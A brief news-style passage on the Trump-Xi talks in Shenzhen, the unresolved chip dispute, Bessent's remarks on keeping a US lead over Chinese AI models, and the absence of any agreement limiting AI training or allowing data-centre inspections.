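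Trump and Xi left their dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The same week, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Nothing the two sides have announced would limit how fast companies in either country train their models or let foreign inspectors into data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
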